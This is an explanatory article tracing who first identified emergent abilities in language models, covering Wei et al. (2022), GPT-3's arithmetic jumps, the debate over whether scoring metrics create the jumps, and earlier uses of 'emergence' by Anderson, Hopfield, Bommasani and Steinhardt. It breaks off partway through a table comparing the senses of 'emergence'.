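# Who First Identified Emergent Abilities in Language Models? The Credit Given to Wei et al. (2022)

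## What are emergent abilities, and what did the 2022 paper say about them?

In AI research, an emergent ability is a skill that small language models lack and larger ones have. A common example is three-digit addition. Models across a wide range of sizes get nearly every sum wrong, but a larger model of the same design gets many of them right. The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and 14 colleagues from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina. The paper went online in June 2022 and was published that August in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal.

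Wei et al. (2022) presented a survey, adapted their general definition from another researcher, and gave a source for every ability they listed. They claimed much less for the paper than later writers do, who often credit it with discovering the phenomenon. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), for example, describes it as the work that introduced the idea.

### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. "Scale" can mean either parameters or training compute. The two usually rise together, but DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many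 parameters as the company's earlier Gopher and took about as much compute to train.

Training aims to lower a number called the loss. The usual version, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Loss falls very regularly with scale. A scaling law is a formula for that fall, typically a power law such as *L* = *a*·*C*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to existing models. They can then estimate a larger model's loss before training it. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

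Users care more about right answers than about loss. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method, to measure how often a model answers correctly. Every benchmark has a random-guess baseline, the score expected from guessing. The baseline is 25% on MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects from mathematics to law, because each question has four options. It is 50% when questions have two options, and roughly zero when the model must write out the answer and only an exact match counts.

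Most of the experiments in the 2022 paper use few-shot prompting, which became popular with GPT-3. The experimenter writes a few solved examples into the model's input, followed by a new case. For example, to classify film reviews, the experimenter might include one review labeled "negative" and then a second review without a label, and the model would supply the missing label. The model's parameters do not change.

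### The definition and the curve

Wei and colleagues begin with a general definition: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." In language models, they call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. As scale increases, performance stays close to random guessing until some threshold, then rises well above chance. They also call this a phase transition, a term from physics for a sharp change in a system's overall behavior.

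The definition covers techniques as well as tasks. A few-shot task is emergent if small models do no better than chance on it and large ones do much better. A method of prompting or finetuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) is emergent if it helps large models but has no effect on small ones or harms them.

The 2022 definition is narrower than some other uses of the word. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that in a broad sense everything a neural network learns is emergent, since engineers design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure. Under the narrower definition, an ability that improves steadily with scale does not count, even if it is surprising that a next-word predictor has it at all.

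The reported thresholds are imprecise. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, is about thirteen times the size of the next, with 13 billion. An ability said to emerge at 175 billion parameters could therefore have appeared anywhere between those two sizes. In a 2023 post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei acknowledged that the rise in performance might look smooth if researchers had models of every size in between. Wei argued that they still couldn't predict the rise from the flat stretch before it, and that limited point seems right.

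An ability does not emerge at the same scale in every model. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, do not, even though it took less compute to train. Wei et al. suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, and state that they do not claim any particular scale is necessary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses their definition but notes that the suddenness is disputed.

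### Where the examples came from

The main table in the paper's journal version has 21 rows, ten for few-shot tasks and eleven for techniques. Each row gives the scale at which the ability appeared, the model that showed it and the earlier paper that reported it. The rows cite 16 different papers in total.

The table's first entry, taken from the GPT-3 paper (Brown et al., 2020), is three-digit addition and subtraction, which GPT-3 could do at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Four- and five-digit problems required the 175-billion-parameter version.

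Word in Context tests whether a model can identify the intended meaning of a word. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) later showed that more scale was enough. Their model PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training FLOPs, scored well above chance without that change of architecture.

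Chain-of-thought prompting, one of the techniques, uses worked examples that include the intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before it answers. On math word problems, this began to help LaMDA at 68 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, while at smaller scales the model did at least as well by answering directly. The table row for this technique cites an earlier 2022 paper with Wei as first author. Wei and Tay reported in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) that the largest models solved 57% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, with the technique.

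The "scratchpad" of Nye and colleagues (2021), who finetuned models to write down intermediate results, has the lowest threshold in the table. It helped LaMDA with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters, while GPT-3 managed three-digit addition without a scratchpad only at more than 300 times that size. Emergent abilities are therefore not limited to very large models.

The sixteen authors had written much of the literature they surveyed, and 14 of the 21 rows cite a paper by at least one of them. Wei was first author of the papers cited in two rows, on chain of thought and on finetuning models to follow instructions. Tay was first author of another, on a search method that stores a collection of documents in the network's parameters. Denny Zhou led the work on least-to-most prompting, which takes a hard problem in stages. Each of the papers that introduced Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM,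 the scratchpad and self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes a majority vote, also had at least one of the sixteen as an author. Wei was also an author of BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, as Quanta Magazine has noted.

The remaining seven come from other people's work. Two are the GPT-3 addition rows, and a third is GPT-3's score on MMLU, from Hendrycks and colleagues (2021). The other four cover mapping concepts such as compass directions onto a world described in text, putting explanations in prompts, telling a model to think step by step, and having a model judge its own answers. So members of the group had found some of these jumps, but they had published them before the survey, and the table's earliest result, GPT-3's arithmetic, came from other researchers.

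### What the authors said about priority

Wei and colleagues state in the introduction that they "survey emergent abilities as observed in a range of prior work", and they repeat this aim a page later. They adapt their general definition of emergence from a 2022 essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and trace it to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They cite Ganguli and colleagues (2022) for the point that nobody can predict performance on certain tasks in advance.

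In a footnote, Wei and colleagues explain that their survey covers only pre-trained Transformers, the type of network behind all the models above. They add that emergent abilities in language processing more broadly could go back to Miller and colleagues (2004), Liang (2005) "or earlier". Miller and colleagues used clusters of words to help a program tag names in text. Liang (2005) is the MIT thesis of Percy Liang, one of the survey's sixteen authors.

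Wei and colleagues had already credited Steinhardt, Anderson, Ganguli and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, and Liang in the June preprint, so the journal's reviewers did not force these acknowledgements on them. By August they had added further analyses of BIG-bench and the row on models judging their own answers, from a paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They had also softened the abstract. In June they wrote that the existence of emergence "implies" that more scaling could bring more abilities, and in August that it "raises the question" of whether it could. They also added a closing statement that they had surveyed results in the existing literature "without proposing new methods or models".

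Two phrases could still mislead someone who reads only the abstract and conclusion. The abstract introduces "an unpredictable phenomenon that we refer to as emergent abilities", which sounds like the announcement of a new finding with a new name. The conclusion calls such abilities "a recently discovered outcome of scaling up language models" without naming the discoverers. The table lists them in its last column, but a reader who skips it may well assume that Wei et al. made the discovery.

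### What the paper added

The paper defined an emergent *ability*, as distinct from emergence in general, which gave researchers a test they could apply to any curve of performance against scale. It also catalogued these abilities. While Brown and colleagues could show what happened within GPT-3, Wei and colleagues plotted GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM on the same axes, so readers could see similar bends in the curves of models from different laboratories.

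The paper also contains some analysis, most of it about scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a smooth improvement starts to look like a leap. Wei and colleagues accepted that exact-match scoring could have this effect, but called it an incomplete explanation at best, because the jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

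Wei et al. took six emergent BIG-bench tasks and compared the score with the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. If the loss fell while the score was still at chance, small models were improving in a way that the score did not reflect. It fell on all six tasks. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities that the models gave to right and wrong answers shifted together at first and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. Wei et al. could not use these results to predict where a jump would come. The test was not new, since they followed the experimental setup of the BIG-bench paper and confirmed its conclusion.

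Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric may create the apparent jumps. Wei replied in the 2023 post that exact match is often what people want, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. Their disagreement is about what the jumps are and doesn't settle who saw them first.

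For the journal version, two authors also sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, based on the shape of their performance curves. They admitted that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgment. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

In the months after publication, Wei and his coauthors continued to describe the paper as a collection of earlier findings. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and coauthor Rishi Bommasani wrote that it "aggregated results" from the two years since GPT-3. Wei and Tay credited the GPT-3 paper with showing the jump in multi-digit addition. In a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei wrote that he had "compiled" abilities that scaling had already revealed. The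 entries fit that description: 67 are BIG-bench tasks, 51 are MMLU subjects, seven come from individual papers, and twelve are prompting or training techniques from the literature.

By 2023 Wei's wording was a little bolder. He called the work a "position paper that defined emergent abilities" and claimed to have shown that they are widespread. Both claims are fair, and neither is about who saw the jumps first. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Tay said that the idea for the paper was mostly Wei's and that he, as second author, had played a supporting role.

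## Which sudden jumps had been measured before the paper appeared?

The earliest result in Wei and colleagues' table dates from May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Over the next two years, researchers at several companies reported similar jumps in general knowledge, programming and dozens of smaller tasks. Some of them noticed that a jump could shrink or vanish if they scored the same answers differently.

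### Arithmetic in GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested all eight sizes of GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Eight were addition and subtraction with two to five digits, and the other two were two-digit multiplication and short expressions such as 6 + (4 × 8). They generated 2,000 problems of each kind, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right.

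The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, solved 100% of the two-digit additions and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems, a tenth of the five-digit ones and 29.2% of the multiplications. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. In the caption to their graph, the researchers called the difference between these two models "a significant jump".

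They also checked whether the model had memorized the sums. They found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. The model often failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

GPT-3's score on two-digit addition was already rising before the largest model size, from 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% at 13 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 73% when the prompt contained one solved example instead of 50. So the size at which GPT-3's addition scores jump depends on the number of digits and on the prompt.

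Besides arithmetic, GPT-3 had shown a jump in natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On ANLI, a difficult set of these problems, every smaller GPT-3 model scored about 33%, almost exactly what guessing would give. In the third of ANLI's three rounds, the largest model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best earlier result. Wei and colleagues left this result out of their table, although it fits their definition fairly well.

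Brown and colleagues reported relatively smooth improvement on most tasks, and much the same on their five word-unscrambling tests. But on one of those tests, which involved removing stray characters from between the letters of a word, the score rose from 27% to 67% between the two largest models. Wei and colleagues list an unscrambling task from BIG-bench as emergent, though the prompts differed, with 100 solved examples in the GPT-3 test and two in the BIG-bench one. They also class BIG-bench's "modified arithmetic" as emergent and its "simple arithmetic" as smooth. It is therefore safer to call a particular test emergent than a whole skill.

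### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

In February 2022, four months before the survey, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described these jumps as a general pattern in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They contrasted "smooth general capability scaling" with "abrupt specific capability scaling". They argued that a model's loss and its average performance across many tasks improve predictably with scale, while its performance on a particular task can jump without warning. They added that it was not clear when or why this happens.

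They compared the two patterns to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is also a tiny part of what a model predicts. If one word in a million in the test text is the answer to a three-digit sum, and the loss on those words falls from 4.6 to 0.1, the average loss falls by 0.0000045, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples, all from earlier papers. One was GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which was under 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

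Another was DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tests. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, a little better than guessing, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. DeepMind's researchers had published the underlying results in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), where they reported that the full model beat the smaller ones on 55 of the 57 subjects, in most cases with "a significant leap in performance". The exceptions were abstract algebra and high school mathematics, where size did not help. But the next largest model had only 7.1 billion parameters, so the improvement could have been gradual between those two sizes.

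In the third example, Google researchers asked models to write short programs. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This is the weakest of the three examples because the smaller model could already do the task some of the time.

Google's researchers also plotted their results in two ways in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Each model wrote many programs for every problem. The share of problems that a model solved at least once rose quite predictably with model size. The share of all its programs that worked, which is the measure Ganguli's group used, was less predictable. So by August 2021, published results had already shown that the same outputs could look smoother or more abrupt depending on how researchers counted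 them.

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that other research had already made all of their individual points "explicitly or implicitly". They described their own contribution as combining these points and drawing out the implications, and did not claim to have discovered the jumps. Eight of them, including Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the GPT-3 paper, which first reported the arithmetic jump.

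### A score for breakthroughs

BIG-bench came out in June 2022, days before Wei et al.'s survey. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers put together 204 tasks for it. On most tasks, scores rose smoothly with model size, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped. The BIG-bench paper called this "breakthrough" behavior. On one arithmetic task, GPT-3's score jumped at 13 billion parameters and that of Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues later sorted the tasks by hand and counted 25 that became emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and 42 more only with PaLM.

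The BIG-bench authors also proposed two numbers to describe the shape of a curve, linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas:

linearity = *I* / √(mean of *d*²)

breakthroughness = *I* / √(median of *d*²)

Here *I* is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. Each *d* is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The formulas differ only in whether they use the mean or the median of the squared changes. One huge change raises the mean a great deal but barely affects the median.

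Suppose six models of increasing size score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60. The gap between the first and last scores is 59, and the steps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 55. The median squared step is 1, so breakthroughness is 59. The mean squared step is about 606 and its square root is 24.6, so linearity is 2.4. If the scores had climbed from 1 to 60 in five equal steps of 11.8, both measures would be 5.

The breakthroughness formula detects a sudden improvement whether or not the ability was absent beforehand, so it does not quite match the 2022 definition of an emergent ability. Scores of 40, 40.1, 40.2, 40.3, 40.4 and 60 give a breakthroughness of 200, more than three times that of the first example, even though the smallest model could already do a fair amount of the task.

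### Does the scoring create the jumps?

Wei and colleagues cite the BIG-bench paper when they say that researchers should consider which metrics they use. Zhao and colleagues credit the same paper with showing that continuous metrics can turn an apparent jump into a smooth curve. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues developed this idea into a full alternative explanation for the jumps.

They start from a model whose loss falls smoothly as a power law, *L* = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative. The probability that the model gets one token (a word, part of a word or, here, a digit) right is then *p* = *e*^(−*L*), which rises smoothly. For a five-digit answer, as in the earlier example, the chance of an exact match is *p*⁵ if the tokens are independent, whereas the expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*), falls steadily as *p*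 rises.

| Chance that each token is right | Fully correct answers | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

In the middle column, a model goes from nearly useless to fairly good, but in the right-hand column, the first model already gets half the digits right. Schaeffer's group acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation matches the general shape of the published curves.

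They tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the outputs the same and counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the jump became a smooth slope. With 2,000 test problems, the lowest score above zero is 0.05%, so a model that is right one time in 10,000 will usually score zero. When they generated more problems, even the small models did better than chance.

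For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the abilities labeled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome. The researchers also produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a sufficiently harsh metric.

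This is good evidence that scoring accounts for much of the sharpness in arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with scale, because the researchers had only four GPT-3 models to work with, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. They could have missed abrupt changes between those sizes.

There is also evidence that some jumps survive a change of metric. Wei and colleagues took three BIG-bench tasks that require a written answer and plotted performance under every metric the benchmark provides, including several that give partial credit. Performance still jumped on all three. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least one of those partial-credit metrics as nonlinear or discontinuous, so this is weak evidence. Better evidence is that on three such tasks the cross-entropy loss, which is continuous, also changed slope where the error rate began to fall. Du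 and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. They proposed defining emergence by pre-training loss instead of model size.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a different objection. She told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

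More recent work suggests that both camps overlooked random variation between training runs. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump is due to chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small models at each size from 200 random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned addition on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and others failing. Some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes, while others gave a sudden breakthrough. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but it changed abruptly when the models went from two layers to three.

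The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They found a similar split in a real language model, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, one cluster of models scored near zero because they had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above the guessing level. Training a GPT-3-sized model 200 times is too expensive, so it is uncertain how far this carries over. But it does make a single sharp curve weak evidence for a fixed threshold, even if the jump is real.

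Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. The loss on a given token typically stays high, drops over a short stretch of training and then levels off. They fit each drop with an S-shaped curve:

loss on the token ≈ *b* + *Δ* · [1 − *σ*(*λ*(*a* − *τ*))]

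In this formula, *a* is the point reached in training, *τ* is the center of the drop, *λ* is its steepness, *Δ* is its size and *b* is the level afterwards. The function *σ* rises from 0 to 1. Different tokens drop at different times, many early and fewer and fewer later, and the sum of these drops is close to a smooth power law. They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model.

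This supports the "tiny slice" explanation that Ganguli and colleagues gave in 2022, with measurements they did not have. It is not direct proof of emergent abilities, because predicting one token is much narrower than being able to add. A token's drop came at a similar time in each run, whereas the addition models of Zhao and colleagues varied widely. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues tested sums longer than any in the training data, while Wang and colleagues tested text of the kind the models had trained on.

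With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues may have seen a new skill appear, or steady progress on single digits may have produced a steep rise in fully correct sums. Either way, they published the curve in May 2020, two years before the survey. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the abilities are real, but they also write that these abilities "were first discovered in the GPT-3 family".

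## Who had already called this emergence?

Brown and colleagues reported GPT-3's jump in arithmetic performance but did not call it emergence. The idea behind the term came from physics and entered discussion of language models in January 2020 as a warning. Over the next two years, several groups wrote that abilities "emerge" as models grow, but they meant different things by the word. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, whose definition Wei and colleagues adapted, tried to distinguish these meanings.

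### Before language models

The philosopher G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875, but both Steinhardt and Wei's group cited Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that scientists could therefore work out from those laws how large systems behave, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

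Anderson's first example is ammonia, a small pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, but flips a tenth as often. Nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flip at a measurable rate, and Anderson thought it no longer made sense to expect flipping at all from sugar, which has about 40 atoms. The same physical laws apply to all four molecules. He added that in very large collections of atoms, such changes become mathematically sharp "phase transitions".

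Anderson never used the word "emergence" in the essay, although *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, an anniversary article by eight scientists, says he "crystallized the idea". He was writing about matter and how the sciences relate to one another. AI researchers later took from him the general idea that more of the same thing can behave in a new way.

The physicist John Hopfield did use the word, and about neural networks. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that stores memories. Each neuron *i* is either on (*V*ᵢ = 1) or off (*V*ᵢ = 0), and each pair of neurons has a connection of strength *T*ᵢⱼ. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield added up one term per pattern:

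*T*ᵢⱼ = Σ (2*V*ᵢ − 1)(2*V*ⱼ − 1)

The connection between two neurons gains 1 for every stored pattern in which they are in the same state and loses 1 for every pattern in which they differ. Once the connections are set, each neuron updates at random moments. It adds up the strengths of its connections to the neurons that are on, then switches on if the total is above zero and off if it is below. Every switch lowers a quantity that works like energy in physics, so the network settles, usually into the stored pattern closest to its starting state. In a 30-neuron network with five stored patterns, this happened more than 90% of the time when the starting state had at most five neurons wrong. A larger network of this kind could recover a full journal reference from a fragment such as "& Wannier, (1941)".

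Hopfield used "emergent" to mean that the memory is a property of the whole network, not of any single neuron. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of his work, compares this to the rigidity of a solid or the polarization of a magnet. His meaning doesn't involve a size threshold. A network could hold about 0.15 patterns per neuron before errors became severe, or 15 patterns for 100 neurons, and he expected the same ratio in all large networks. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to size, which would be smooth improvement rather than emergence by Wei et al.'s definition. The 1982 and 2022 papers have similar titles but describe different things.

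### The idea reaches language models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) applied Anderson's phrase to language models four months before the GPT-3 paper. The researchers trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that doubling the parameter count lowered the loss by about 5%. At that rate, a hundredfold increase lowers it by about 30%.

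In their discussion, they wrote that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and that smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared the loss to the size of an economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it. They quoted "more is different" in the same passage but did not mention emergence there.

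They conjectured this without giving an example of a hidden change. But Kaplan, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both this paper and the GPT-3 paper, so some of the people who reported the arithmetic jump in May 2020 had raised the possibility in January.

The word "emerge" appears in a report on an October 2020 workshop about GPT-3, held by researchers from OpenAI and from universities including Stanford. In the report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) noted that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from examples in its input, while GPT-2, a similar model with 1.5 billion parameters, had shown only some ability to do tasks it had not trained for. Participants found it remarkable that such capabilities "emerge merely from scaling" the model and its training data.

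"Emerge" is an everyday verb, and Tamkin and colleagues did not define it, so it would be a stretch to call this a theory of emergence. For the same reason, it is hard to say who first used the word about language models. One participant said the growth in capabilities felt like "a law of physics or thermodynamics" because it was so stable and predictable, nearly the opposite of what Wei and colleagues would stress in 2022. That participant may have been thinking of average performance, where the description fits. Deep Ganguli, one of the report's four authors, later led the 2022 paper that contrasted smooth averages with abrupt gains on single tasks.

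### A central theme at Stanford

In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford made emergence a main topic of a long report on "foundation models", their name for models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, summed up the importance of these models in two words, "emergence" and "homogenization". Homogenization is the trend towards building everything on the same few models, so that a flaw in one spreads to every system that depends on it.

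"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) defined emergence as behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and described it as having increased over the previous 30 years. With early machine learning, the way to perform a task emerged from examples, where programmers had previously written it out. With deep learning, the features a network uses to make predictions emerged too. With foundation models, whole functions also emerged, such as in-context learning, the ability to take on a task from a prompt alone.

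This definition doesn't depend on size, so even a small spam filter that learns its rules from labeled emails satisfies it. A few pages later, though, Bommasani and colleagues write of "surprising emergence which results from scale". Their example is in-context learning in GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to learn in context or expected it to. So they were already using "emergence" in two senses, and the second is close to the one in the 2022 survey.

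The example is weaker evidence about model size than it looks, because OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on far more text than GPT-2, 570 gigabytes compared with 40.

A month later, Hendrycks, Carlini and two colleagues, one of them Steinhardt, treated emergence as a safety problem in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). In a section on "emergent hazardous capabilities", they wrote that large models often have abilities their designers do not know about, with "novel and qualitatively distinct capabilities emerging as scale increases". Their first example was arithmetic, which GPT-3 gained as it grew, without explicit training.

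They put two rather different cases beside the arithmetic. In one, a network's performance on new problems rose from chance to perfect late in training, while its loss on the training examples hardly moved. In the other, users of a model that links images and text found, after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to their requests produced much better pictures. The users had discovered something the model could already do. All three cases are surprises, which may be what matters to someone worried about safety, but only the arithmetic is an ability that appeared as models got larger.

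Hendrycks and colleagues asked for tools to "better foresee unexpected jumps in capabilities", and urged large research groups to scan their models for abilities that nobody had yet observed. Nine months before the survey, they had discussed emergence, scale and unexpected jumps together in one short section, using the example that would later come first in Wei et al.'s table. Bommasani's group had already written of emergent capabilities in their abstract, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave no test for deciding which abilities qualify.

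### Steinhardt's definition

In October 2021, the Stanford center behind the foundation models report published Steinhardt's short response to it, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. Steinhardt agreed that emergence and homogenization were the right themes, but thought the report had defined emergence wrongly. He wrote that behavior nobody explicitly constructed is the mark of a self-organizing system, and that such systems tend to produce emergence but are not the same thing. He proposed that emergence means that "qualitative changes in behavior arise from varying a quantitative parameter", an idea he credited to "More Is Different".

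Ice shows the difference. A change in one number, its temperature, turns it from a solid into a liquid, even though ice is a very simple system. The spam filter, by contrast, learned its rules by itself, but making it bigger need not lead to anything new.

Steinhardt then applied the definition to language models, starting with few-shot learning. He saw a first hint of it in 2018, in work by Radford and colleagues, and by 2021 it was everywhere. He found arithmetic "more striking" because it emerged in GPT-3 with only a 30-fold increase in size. (He probably meant the step from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 26.) Brown and colleagues had published this arithmetic curve the year before, and Steinhardt explicitly called it emergence eight months before the survey.

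He treated suddenness as separate from emergence. He wrote that emergent behavior often, but not always, appears quickly at some threshold, and he called phase transitions the "companion" of emergence. Speed mattered to him because institutions often need years or decades to respond to new capabilities, which by his estimate go from first signs to general use in six months to five years. If a model suddenly became good at hacking, there might be no time to prepare.

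In January 2022 he expanded the argument into a series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*. The main post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, came out on January 11 and states the distinction more firmly. It defines emergence as any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and a phase transition as a sharp change of this kind. Uranium is an example of a sharp change, since a small amount does nothing special but enough of it, packed densely, produces a nuclear reaction. The division of labor emerges gradually, because almost everyone in a small population has to farm or hunt, and more people can do other work as the population grows.

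The post gives four examples from the history of machine learning. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from data, and faster computers later made it practical to train deep neural networks. The third is few-shot learning. On one translation task, GPT-3's BLEU score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The fourth is "grokking", the late jump during training that Hendrycks's group had also mentioned. Small networks learned their training examples perfectly within 1,000 steps but got almost every new problem wrong. After about 100,000 steps they suddenly began to improve on new problems, and by a million they were nearly perfect.

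Steinhardt did not always keep to his own distinction. Later in the post he calls all four examples phase transitions, although the first took decades. A researcher proposed statistical translation in 1949, and IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988. That example and the one about computers are also changes in what researchers could do, rather than abilities that a model gained.

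Steinhardt's post also lists cases he considered less clear-cut, and this list is closer to the survey's. It includes GPT-3's arithmetic and a 2021 finding by Wei and colleagues that finetuning models to follow instructions harmed small models and helped large ones. Both have a row in the survey's 2022 table. So Steinhardt had placed a few-shot task and a training technique under the same heading by January 2022, five months before the survey did.

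In the series' *Appendix*, he called it "pretty sketchy" to extrapolate from four examples and acknowledged that he might have picked them because they made a good story. He therefore looked at other sciences, found that emergence was very common, especially in biology, and concluded that people should expect it in machine learning too. That is a reasonable argument for expecting surprises of some kind, but it gives no way to predict which abilities will appear or at what model size.

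A week after the main post, Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, summarized emergent behavior as new capabilities that nobody designed or intended and arise "simply as a result of scaling". His summary includes part of the Stanford definition he had criticized in October. In large language models, being undesigned and arising from scaling usually go together, which helps explain why people confuse them so easily.

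### What Wei and colleagues narrowed

By early 2022, then, writers on AI were using "emergence" in at least four senses.

| Sense | Who used it | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Induced rather than designed | Bommasani and colleagues, as their definition | Anything a network learns, at any size |
| Qualitative change with scale | Steinhardt, as his definition; Hendrycks and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues, on in-context learning | Few-shot learning, even if it came gradually |
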